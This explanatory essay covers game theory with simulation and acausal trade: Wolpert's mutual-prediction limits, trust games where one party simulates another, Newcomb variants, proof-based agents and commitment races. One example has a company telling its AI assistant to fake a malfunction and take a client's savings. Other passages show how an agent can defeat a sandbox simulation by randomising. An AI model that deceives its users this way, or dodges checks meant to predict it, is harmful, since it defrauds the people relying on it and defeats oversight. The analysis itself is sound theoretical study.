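The theorem is much weaker when predictions only have to be probably right, because the conflict in its proof can then be rare. Wolpert shows that two distinguishable devices can both have accuracies as close to 1 as one likes. For example, suppose both devices have setup 1 in 94 percent of cases, and each of the other three combinations of setups occurs in 2 percent. Their answers match when both have setup 1 and are opposite otherwise. With setup 1, A predicts that B's answer matches its own, and is right in 94 cases out of 96. With setup 2, A predicts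 that B's answer is the opposite, and is always right. A's accuracy is about 0.98, and so is B's.

A stricter form of independence again limits how accurately the two devices can predict each other. Suppose each device has two equally likely setups, and one device's setup gives no information about the other's. Wolpert proves that the product of their accuracies is then at most 1/4. The same formulas imply the slightly stronger result that the accuracies add up to at most 1, so if one device is perfect, the other can do no better than chance.

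If the devices are equally good, each can have an accuracy of at most 1/2. A device can reach this by being right 75 percent of the time on both questions, which is the break-even point in that Prisoner's Dilemma, or by being perfect on one question and at chance on the other, as in the table about trade. A trader who only needs to know whether its partner will cooperate would much prefer the second way.

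The limit also depends on the two setups being equally likely. If each device independently has its less common setup 4 percent of the time, Wolpert's general formula allows both to have an accuracy of 0.96. Two agents can therefore both predict each other very accurately if they nearly always ask whether the other will cooperate and rarely ask anything that would cause a conflict.

### Copies and near-copies

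The standard acausal traders are copies of each other. The theorem does not cover exact copies that receive the same input, because they always have the same setup and so are not distinguishable. Wolpert proves that when each device's setup determines the other's, either both devices infer each other or neither does.

If the two agents are exact copies, neither can predict the other. They always give the same answer, so if both try to answer "Will my copy say no?", both are wrong whether they say yes or no. They can still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each only needs to know that their choices will match. According to a comment on *acausal normalcy*, evidential cooperation in large worlds also needs no simulation, because it relies on similarity between agents.

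The theorem can apply to copies whose setups vary separately. Wolpert counts two devices as copies if the same combinations of setup and conclusion are possible for each, which would cover two computers of the same model working on different problems. Such copies can be distinguishable. If they are, at most one can infer the other, and Wolpert constructs a pair in which one does. Two agents can therefore be built alike even though only one can predict the other.

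Wolpert defines a stronger ability, in which one device can fix another's setup at any value and correctly answer either question about the resulting conclusion. This is closer to simulation, because the first device can determine what the other would do from any starting point. No two devices can have this ability over each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

Another limit comes from counting questions. Suppose A can ask 10 different questions and answer each with yes or no. To ask about every combination of question and answer, B needs at least 20 questions of its own. A would then need at least 40 to do the same for B. Wolpert proves that no two devices with finite lists of questions can each ask about every such combination for the other, even if the devices are identical.

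If two near-copies differ only in small ways and usually face the same situation, their setups are strongly correlated, and each may predict the other correctly nearly all the time, as in the example with accuracies of 0.98. But if their situations can vary independently, they can't both be guaranteed to answer every question about the other correctly.

### Knowing a policy

An agent can know something useful about a partner without being able to answer every question about it. Wolpert shows that for any given fact, some possible device infers it. Which facts a device cannot infer depends on the device, and it may well be able to infer another agent's policy.

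Suppose A can predict B's choice, and A's policy is to cooperate if and only if B does. B cannot predict A in return, but if B knows A's policy, it knows that A will match its choice. This is enough for B to choose without first predicting A's act. B couldn't predict that act without already knowing its own choice, because A's act depends on it.

The artificial agent in Soares and Fallenstein's example was in B's position relative to its programmers. Learning a stranger's policy is harder, and B might need a proof or a shared norm to do it.

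If two agents are independent, at most one can predict the other with certainty, and possibly neither can. This holds even if they have equal computing power, because neither could then run the other to completion, and the theorem would still apply to any other method of prediction.

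## What happens to a bargain when only one party can simulate the other?

Two agents cannot each simulate the other to completion, but a much stronger agent can simulate a weaker one that relies on a coarse model of it. Kovařík and colleagues analysed games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn which action the other will take. It then plays a best response, the action with the highest payoff given what it has learned. The simulated player either doesn't know whether the other has simulated it or cannot react to being simulated.

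### A trust game with a simulator

The paper's main example is about two parties in contact, but it requires only that one can predict the other. A company called Bobble offers Alice an AI assistant to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts Bobble and its AI cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out, or pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI in a sandbox and then trust it only if it is going to cooperate. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

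| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice cannot simulate Bobble, they make no deal. If she trusted Bobble, Bobble would earn more by defecting, so she declines to trade and both get nothing.

When Alice has the option to simulate Bobble, the players can reach a Nash equilibrium in which both randomise and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If Alice always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save 7 by trusting Bobble without simulating. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect.

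Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's expected payoffs are then

- from trusting blindly, 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d
- from simulating, 18(1 − d) − 7d = 18 − 25d.

She is willing to mix the two only if they are equal, which happens when 100d = 7. Bobble therefore defects 7 percent of the time.

Now suppose Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whichever she does. If it defects, it earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, for an average of 150(1 − s). The two payoffs are equal when 1 − s = 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6.

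Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Both would otherwise have had nothing, so these are also their gains. Bobble gets as much as it would if it were honest and Alice always trusted it, so only Alice loses from the distrust. She gets 8.75 less than she would in that case. About 5.83 of this is what she spends on simulation, 1.75 is profit she misses when Bobble defects, and 1.17 is money that Bobble takes.

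Simulation makes a deal possible, but the old outcome can still occur. If Bobble defects at least 72 percent of the time, simulating Bobble leaves Alice worse off on average than walking out, so she walks out without running the simulation.

### The effect of cheaper simulation

If simulation costs c instead of 7, the same calculation gives Bobble a defection probability of d = c/100 and Alice a payoff of 25 − 1.25c. At a cost of 1, Bobble defects 1 percent of the time and Alice gets 23.75. If the cost is above 20, Alice would do better to walk out.

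Alice's probability of simulating stays at 5/6 throughout this range. It only has to be high enough to remove Bobble's temptation to defect, which doesn't depend on Alice's simulation cost. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump, changing the cost changes the simulated player's behavior but not the simulator's strategy. An agent with enough computing power to simulate at almost no cost would therefore not need to simulate more often than a weaker one, but could expect its partners to be more honest.

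If someone paid Alice to simulate Bobble, she would always do it. Bobble would then in effect move first, knowing that Alice would see its action and respond. The same outcome is possible when simulation is free, but other equilibria can remain. In the trust game, moving first leads Bobble to cooperate, because Alice would walk out if she saw Bobble defect.

In what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalised trust game, both players would do better than in any of the game's equilibria if the simulated player openly committed to an action first. They prove that, except in some such games with tied payoffs, allowing simulation creates a new equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

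### Games in which simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10, and the simulated player pays the simulator 1 if the numbers match and receives 1 if they don't. The simulator can expect to lose 0.8 per game without simulation, but wins 1 every time if simulation is free.

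In other games, the simulated player gains and the simulator loses. In the paper's example, the simulator chooses the row and receives the first payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the row player does. The row player's best response is Down, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player is certain to simulate the column player, the column player can choose Right instead, because the row player's best response to Right is Up. The column player then gets 2 and the row player gets 1. Being able to simulate can therefore leave a player worse off, even when simulation is free and optional.

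Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The second player would keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could steal that share by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so it wouldn't try, and the business would go ahead. If the first player can simulate the second with little computation, however, it can learn the password and take the money. The second player foresees this and refuses to take part, so neither earns anything. A weaker agent may likewise avoid a partner that can learn too much about it.

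In one game, both players do best when simulation takes some effort, but not so much that it is never used. Either player can decline to play, and the terms are unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and to the other player if it always does. Kovařík and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient way to determine whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game, though the question is easy to answer when simulation takes little effort and no payoffs are tied.

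### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a simulator

In the trust game, only Alice needed protection. Once she knew the AI would cooperate, trusting it was her best option, so Bobble had no reason to worry about her. In an acausal trade, each party gives something up for the other, so each could gain by cheating.

Suppose the stronger agent simulates the weaker one in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Its best response is to defect whether it sees that the weaker agent will cooperate (it gets 3 instead of 2) or defect (1 instead of 0). The simulation never changes the stronger agent's choice, so it is worth nothing to that agent. The weaker agent can work this out from a coarse model of the stronger, and it defects too.

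Letting the stronger agent simulate the weaker one without using any resources doesn't help. The weaker agent would then in effect move first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would still expect the stronger agent to defect whatever it did. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not a generalised trust game. The earlier bargain over resources has the same problem. However sure the stronger agent is that the weaker one has spent its unit as agreed, spending x units in return only leaves it with x fewer.

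The weaker agent could rely on the stronger if cooperating were the best reply to cooperation. If mutual cooperation were worth 4 to each player instead of 2, for example, a simulator that saw cooperation would cooperate too. The game would then be a Stag Hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does but fears that the other won't. In an exchange of burdensome favours, however, each agent does better by accepting a favour without returning it. Simulation then lets the stronger agent trust the weaker without giving the weaker agent a reason to trust it in return.

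Trade requires a stronger agent that does not simply play a best response. Suppose it is a conditional cooperator, which simulates the weaker agent and copies its move. The weaker agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If simulation costs c, the stronger agent gets 2 − c when both cooperate, so both do better than under mutual defection as long as c is less than 1. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is much like this. Kovařík and colleagues note that the problem resembles a trust game with simulation, except that the predictor's behaviour is usually fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what would benefit the predictor.

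The weaker agent also needs reason to believe that its partner is a conditional cooperator. Let g be the probability it assigns to this, and suppose the partner always defects if it isn't one. Cooperating is worth 2g and defecting is worth 1, so the weaker agent should cooperate if g is above 1/2. If the simulation is right only a fraction r of the time, g must be above 1/(4r − 2). With 90 percent accuracy, g must be above 62.5 percent.

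Better terms for the weaker agent reduce the confidence it needs that the stronger will keep its side. In the resource bargain, under Nash's rule without modelling costs or doubts, the stronger agent gave 5/3 units, worth 5 to the weaker, in return for something that cost the weaker 1. On those terms, the weaker agent gains on average if it thinks the stronger has more than a one-in-five chance of keeping its side, but it still can't get this confidence from simulation.

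A stronger agent might sincerely refuse to exploit cooperators and yet be tempted to save c by cooperating without simulating. If it feels free to do so, the trust game's difficulty returns. Suppose the weaker agent defects with probability d. Simulating and matching is worth 2(1 − d) + d − c, while cooperating blindly is worth 2(1 − d). These are equal when d = c. In the resulting equilibrium, the stronger agent simulates only half the time and gets 2 − 2c, whereas always simulating would have given it 2 − c. Its policy must therefore commit it to simulating as well as to matching. Keeping such a policy means giving up c every time, so the stronger agent would need some reason to keep it, such as its effect on other possible partners.

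### A weaker agent that can toss a coin

The model assumes that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the result of any randomising. A weaker agent may be able to prevent this with very little computing power, by using a physical source of randomness. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns only the probabilities with which the other player will act.

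This trust game has slightly different payoffs. If Alice lends money to Bob's robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each get 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot costs 2. If the robot cooperates with probability p, Alice's expected gain from trusting it is 120p − 100, which is positive when p is above 5/6.

Suppose Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates. He would gain by replacing it with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, since Alice would still trust it after simulating it. At 85 percent, her expected gain from trusting the robot just covers the cost of simulating it. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust, so she would still trust a robot that cooperates 5/6 of the time (about 83 percent). Bob therefore lowers the rate to 5/6, where Alice expects to gain nothing from trusting. She can no longer recover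 the 2 that simulating costs, so she doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

This kind of simulation provably creates no equilibrium that is better for both players in any game where the simulated player observes the other's move before acting. It can help if Alice can trust Bob partially without the robot detecting it. Suppose a safer arrangement pays each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, while a defection costs her only 25 and gains Bob 25. If the robot cooperates with probability p, this arrangement is worth 35p − 25 to her, so she prefers full trust only if p is above 75/85, or about 88 percent. Bob then has a reason to keep p from falling below that figure, because partial trust earns him less. In equilibrium, he usually uses a robot that cooperates with 88 percent probability, but 8 percent of the time he uses one that always defects. Alice sometimes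 simulates the robot and otherwise gives partial trust. She gains about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

Randomness can also protect a trade. In the password example, if the simulator cannot predict the second player's random numbers, it cannot learn a password chosen with them, so the trade can go ahead.

Bob can exploit Alice because she will accept any robot that leaves her no worse off. A stronger agent that cooperates conditionally need not exploit the weaker one. Suppose the stronger agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs the weaker one once, with fresh random numbers, and copies the result. If the weaker agent cooperates with probability p, so does the stronger. The weaker agent gets 1 if both defect. The stronger agent's cooperation adds 2 to that payoff and the weaker agent's own cooperation subtracts 1, so the weaker agent's expected payoff is 1 + 2p − p = 1 + p, which is highest when it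 always cooperates.

Running more simulations can leave the stronger agent worse off. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers a predictor in Newcomb's problem that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The best policy is then to take one box with a probability of about 99.98 percent, because rarely taking both boxes will seldom change the majority. This gains only eight cents on average over always taking one box. Under the same rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weaker agent does best by defecting about 9 percent of the time. Its payoff rises from 2 to about 2.04, while the stronger agent's falls from 2 to about 1.84, before the cost of simulation. The majority predicts the weaker agent's choice better than a single run does, but it gives that agent less incentive to cooperate.

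### An agent that may be the simulation

So far the weaker agent has chosen its policy as if that choice determined what the simulator would see. This makes sense for Bobble, which instructs its AI before Alice looks. In an acausal trade, the weaker agent usually has to make the decision itself. A causal reasoner in that position would conclude that its act cannot affect a simulation run elsewhere, so it would defect even against a known conditional cooperator.

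But a faithful simulation of this agent would reason in exactly the same way. If nothing in its experience shows whether it is the original or the simulation, it should give some probability to each. Philosophers call this a self-locating belief, because it concerns where in the world the agent is and not what the world is like. Neal and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, both work through the consequences for Newcomb's problem. If the chooser is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the second box. If it is the original, taking one box loses $1,000. With a probability of ½ for each, taking one box is better by

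½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

even by causal reasoning.

The same reasoning applies in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a conditional cooperator that simulates its partner. Let w be the weaker agent's probability of being the simulation. If it is the simulation, cooperating causes the stronger agent to cooperate, which raises the original's payoff by 2. If it is the original, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1. Cooperating is therefore better if 2w > 1 − w, which means w > 1/3. If w = 1/2, the average gain from cooperating is 1/2.

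A causal reasoner can thus have a reason to trade with a much stronger agent that it would not have with an equal. Neal holds that players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma should defect even if they think alike, because neither is simulating the other. The stronger agent has no such reason to trade with the weaker one, since it knows the weaker one cannot simulate it, so its cooperation still has to come from its policy.

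This argument works only if the simulation cares about what happens to the original. Neal considers a simulated person who expects to be switched off after choosing and has no interest in anyone else's money. That person should decide as if they were the original, which for a causal reasoner means taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being whose thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and who may be the original. It is easier to assume the simulation cares when the agent's goal is about the outside world. An agent that wants more staples to exist, for example, wants the same thing whether or not it is a simulation.

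How the weaker agent assigns probabilities also matters. Cooper and colleagues discuss a predictor that simulates the chooser only if a coin lands tails, and otherwise fills the box at random. Suppose the stronger agent uses this method in the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying the simulation's choice on tails and choosing at random on heads. Its act then matches the weaker agent's 75 percent of the time. On a view called halfing, the weaker agent learns nothing about the coin from facing the choice. It gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits this equally between being the original and being the simulation, so w is 1/4. On the rival view, called thirding, it is equally likely to be the original on heads, the original on tails or the simulation on tails, so w is 1/3.

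With these payoffs, a causal reasoner that follows the halfing view defects, while one that follows the thirding view is indifferent. An evidential reasoner is also indifferent at 75 percent accuracy. This agreement reflects a more general result. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the other party's response varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act, causal reasoning with a generalised form of thirding allows the policy that looks best in advance, though it may also allow others. They also show that for some responses that jump, no reasonable way of assigning self-locating beliefs will always work. A stronger agent's response would have such a jump if it cooperated only with partners certain to cooperate.

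The simulation has to be good enough that the agent inside cannot tell that it is simulated. Neal doubts that anyone could copy a human brain perfectly, because quantum physics forbids exact copying, but notes that a program on a digital computer is easy to duplicate along with an artificial environment. Neal also assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. Someone who denied this could infer from their own consciousness that they were the original. In an acausal trade, the stronger agent must also reproduce the surroundings of a partner it cannot observe. It may have to simulate a typical agent in plausible surroundings, and a weaker agent that knew its situation was unusual could then be fairly sure that it was not the simulation.

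### Simulating both parties together

If being unsure whether it is real can give the weaker agent a reason to cooperate, it might also give the stronger agent one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that runs both players' programs together and shows both players the result before they act. A single simulation of this kind doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have seen it know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect.

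The result changes if the simulated players also see a simulation, whose players see another, and so on. The device has a small chance, say 1 percent, of not running the next simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Any player may be inside a simulation that others are watching. Suppose each player cooperates unless it has seen a defection at a deeper level. A player that defects gains 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, every player above it defects, and the real players end up with 1 each instead of 2. A player that has just used the device, whether or not the device ran a simulation, should think it 99 percent likely that it is simulated, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever the device runs each further simulation with a probability of at least ½.

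Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with an uncertain end. It therefore allows unfair outcomes as well as fair ones, including some in which one player forces the other to accept occasional exploitation. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also breaks down if the players know the maximum number of simulations. Players who see that many simulations know they are real and defect. Those one level down foresee this and defect as well, and so on down to the deepest level. Cooperation therefore requires the players to be uncertain about the computing limit.

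Joint simulation makes each player answerable to the other without relying on a disputed decision theory. But the device needs both programs and enough computing power to run them, and both parties must trust whoever operates it. Agents who have never been in contact have no such operator. The stronger agent could not be the operator, because it would have to finish running its own program before it could decide what to do.

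## Can the party that predicts less come out ahead?

An agent that can simulate its partner may get the smaller share of a bargain. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and an artificial agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither receives anything.

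The human doesn't know how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee this and can get at most $1, by writing 1. So the human writes 9 and receives $9, while the agent receives $1.

The human relied on a coarse model in which the agent knows the human's number and writes whichever number earns it the most money. On this model, the agent answers any number n below 10 with 10 − n, so the human can choose how to split the money. Writing 10 would be a mistake, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. The agent knows far more about the human than the human knows about it, but it learns only the human's number from its simulation and takes that number as given.

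Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to an "epistemic high ground", and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. The human can foresee the agent's reply only because the agent predicts so well, and would have no idea what number a poor predictor would write. This answers a commenter in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online discussion of the game, who objects that the human must be a perfect predictor too. Another commenter notes that the result would be the same if the human showed the agent the number and left the room. The agent's ability to predict replaces this announcement, so the example is relevant to parties that cannot communicate.

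The agent's predictions don't have to be perfect. In a smaller game from the same discussion, each player effectively chooses between 1 and 2, and the total must not exceed 3. Writing 1 always earns $1. Writing 2 earns $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing otherwise, so 2 is better if the opponent is right more than half the time. In the original game, suppose an agent that fails to foresee a 9 writes 5. Writing 9 then beats writing 5 if the agent is right more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56 percent.

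### Chicken against an omniscient driver

Several commenters compare the number game to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), listing the omniscient driver's rank first.

| | Person swerves | Person drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Omniscient driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Omniscient driver drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

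In the game of Chicken, if a person swerves, an omniscient opponent foresees it and drives on. If the person drives on, the opponent has to swerve to avoid a crash. A person who knows the opponent is omniscient therefore drives on and gets their best outcome. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the political scientist Steven Brams (1983) examined all 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the outcomes without ties. Omniscience puts a player at this disadvantage in six of them, including Chicken.

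In two more of the 78 games, omniscience makes both players worse off. A game with the following ranks fits Brams's description.

| | Person trusts | Person holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Omniscient player shows restraint** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Omniscient player grabs** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both players prefer the outcome where the person trusts and the omniscient player shows restraint to the one where the person holds back. But an omniscient player that foresaw trust would grab, so the person holds back and gets only their second-best outcome. Acausal trade is closer to this game than to Chicken, because the stronger agent is tempted to cheat.

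Brams resolves the paradox by changing the rules to let players respond to each other's initial choices with further moves. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. Even if Brams's solution works, agents that never meet cannot use it, because they cannot see and answer each other's moves.

### When an agent simulates its predictor

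In Chicken and the number game, the weaker player gains from the stronger player's ability to predict. The stronger party loses in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so it uses a coarse model of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the predictor in full.

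In the ordinary version, this agent would take only the second box. Here it can first run the predictor and find out whether that box holds $1 million. It then no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. It would have done better with a decision procedure that the predictor could recognise as taking only the second box.

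The simulator in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected because it was assumed to play a best response. Drescher's problem suggests that even an agent that would cooperate with its own copy may also defect if it works out its partner's choice before settling its own. It would then treat the weaker agent's cooperation as fixed, and the trade would fail.

### Two cases with proofs

Modeling the parties as programs that act on proofs makes the problem precise. Below, one party uses Peano Arithmetic and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything Peano Arithmetic proves about numbers is true.

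The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each, it looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the second box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

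| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited length | Peano Arithmetic, any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Peano Arithmetic, any length | ZFC, limited length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Both results depend on the same lemma. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that a program will stop within a certain number of steps and output either 1 or 2. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program outputs 1 if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it does. If Peano Arithmetic proves it, it is true, because Peano Arithmetic is sound. If the program outputs 1, listing every step of the run gives a proof of this in Peano Arithmetic. That proof may be enormous, but the ZFC proof only has to show that it exists. A party that can search only for short proofs can therefore reason about a computation that it could never carry out.

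When the agent uses ZFC, the lemma applies to the agent itself. The agent can quickly prove that it takes one box if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it does, and the predictor fills the box if and only if there is such a proof. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It first looks for a way to get $1,001,000, but finds none if ZFC is consistent. A proof that taking both boxes leads to that sum would make the agent take both, and the predictor would then leave the second box empty, contradicting the proof. So the agent takes one box, the predictor proves this by tracing the agent's steps, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

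When the predictor uses ZFC, the lemma applies to it. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove that the box is full, so it proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 and takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that too, and the best payoff it can then prove is $1,000 from taking both. The agent takes both boxes either way. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

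The agent with the unlimited search ends up with $999,000 less than the one with the limited search. The comparison doesn't isolate computing power, because the two agents also have different axioms. One objection is that the test is unfair to the agent using Peano Arithmetic, because it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent and so cannot establish that the predictor is reliable. Taking both boxes may be the right choice for an agent in that position. Slepnev's earlier formal model, from 2011, is open to the same objection.

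Some worry about the agent's reasoning remains despite this objection. The agent proves that taking one box would lead to $0, whereas an agent that was merely unsure about the predictor might be expected to prove nothing about the result of taking one box. The agent treats the empty box as a given, although the box is empty only because the predictor has worked out how the agent decides.

### Blackmail by a simple opponent

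Game theorists found a similar advantage for weak players in repeated games, where two players play the same game many times. One player has to use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, while the other has no such limit. Each state determines the automaton's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next.

These games are only analogies for acausal trade, because the players see each other's moves and can respond in later rounds. The stronger player learns how the automaton works by playing against it, whereas a stronger agent in an acausal trade would have to simulate its partner. In both settings, though, the weaker party can gain by choosing a rule that the stronger party will discover and adapt to.

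Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton the weaker player could choose. The weaker player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" the unlimited player. It knows that the unlimited player will find the most profitable response to any automaton, so it can pick an automaton for which that response is also good for the weaker player.

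In an invented example, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is played with the payoffs used earlier. The weaker player's automaton defects for one round, cooperates for two, and then starts again. It moves on to the next step only if the stronger player cooperates. If the stronger player defects while the automaton cooperates, the automaton adds an extra round of defection before restarting, and again waits for cooperation before moving on.

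A stronger player that always cooperates gets 0, 2 and 2, for an average of about 1.33. If it defects in the last round of each cycle, it gets 0, 0, 2 and 3, for an average of 1.25. If it always defects, it averages 1. The stronger player therefore does best by always cooperating, which gives the automaton 3, 2 and 2, for an average of about 2.33. If both had always cooperated, each would have averaged 2.

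Gilboa and Samet's result covers only automata that can get from any state to any other. As Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, this excludes "vengeful" automata, which might punish an opponent forever for a single early move. No strategy is best against all vengeful automata, because the stronger player may do irreparable damage before it knows which automaton it is facing. Fortnow and Whang extend the result to every finite automaton by judging the stronger player's strategy only after an initial learning period.

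Learning can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock, defecting until the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves. For any strategy the stronger player uses, some automaton of this kind with n states will defect for the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. With 21 states, that is more than a million rounds.

The weaker player loses this advantage in a zero-sum game. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can then drive any finite automaton down to its security level, the most it could guarantee itself without randomising. In matching pennies, the automaton therefore loses almost every round in the long run. Fortnow and Whang attribute the difference to rewards and punishments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most the stronger player can get in a round depends on whether the weaker one cooperates. In matching pennies, a player that predicts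 correctly wins the same amount whether the other shows heads or tails, so the weaker player cannot reward or punish the stronger one.

### How much larger the stronger player must be

Even in a zero-sum game, a weaker player may be safe from an opponent that is much larger but not unlimited. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies zero-sum games in which both players use automata, which they can choose at random. If the smaller automaton has n states and the larger has n², or even n¹⁰⁰, the larger player's advantage disappears as n grows. The average payoff approaches what each side can guarantee by randomising in the one-shot game, which in matching pennies means breaking even.

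The smaller player can protect itself by drawing n moves at random and building an automaton that repeats them forever, ignoring the opponent. Each time the sequence restarts, the larger automaton's current state determines how it will respond to the moves that follow. Ben-Porath shows that, from any given starting state, the larger automaton does noticeably better than the one-shot value against only an exponentially small share of the possible sequences. It would therefore need exponentially many states in n to do well against most of them.

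With enough states, the larger player can work out which automaton it faces and then play the best reply to every move. If the smaller player's automaton has n states, Ben-Porath's construction allows up to n states for each automaton that player might have chosen. In matching pennies, there are 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ such automata. For n = 10 this is about 10²³, so about 10²⁴ states are enough to guarantee that the smaller player loses in the long run. A moderate advantage in computing power may help very little in such a contest.

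### Refusing unfair demands

A player that predicts less comes out ahead in the number game only if the stronger agent accepts whatever is left. Suppose the agent's policy is instead to write the rest of the $10 if the human writes 5 or less, and to write 5 if the human writes more. A human who knows this policy will write 5, since any higher number earns nothing.

Such a policy works only if the human expects it. Let h be the probability the human assigns to it, and suppose the agent otherwise accepts any demand. Writing 9 earns the human 9(1 − h) on average, while writing 5 earns 5 either way, so the human should write 5 if h is above 4/9. A commenter on the number game suggests that the agent would gain by turning itself into an agent that always writes 9. But if the human hadn't heard of the change, both would write 9 and get nothing.

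The agent must also consider how many of the humans it might face would respond to its policy. It gets $1 each time if it accepts every demand for 9. If it refuses, it gets $5 from each human who lowers their demand to 5 and nothing from the rest, so refusing is better if more than a fifth of them respond. Refusing would be a mistake against a human who acts on an old rumour and would write 9 whatever the agent's policy.

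The agent doesn't have to refuse every demand for more than $5. If it accepts a demand for $9 a little less than 5/9 of the time, the human expects less than $5 on average. It can refuse smaller demands less often. Suppose the human honestly believes that $6 is fair, and the agent accepts this 80 percent of the time. The human then gets $4.80 on average and the agent $3.20. The human gains nothing by asking for more than $5, but the two still usually reach a deal when they disagree slightly about what is fair.

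In the earlier bargain over resources, the stronger agent gained from any trade in which it gave fewer than 3 units. If its policy were to accept any such trade, a weaker agent could demand 2.9 units. The weaker agent would then gain 7.7 and the stronger 0.1, compared with 4 and 1.33 under Nash's rule. But a tough demand works only on a stronger agent that is already committed to returning favours.

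### Commitment races

If the side that commits first gets the better terms, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong among agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

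"First" here refers to how early in its own reasoning an agent commits, not to clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the others as it reasons, and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. A weaker agent that settles on a demand after very little thought can therefore be first, even if it lived a billion years after the stronger one. The stronger agent discovers the demand when it simulates the weaker one, and may adapt if it hasn't yet settled its own policy.

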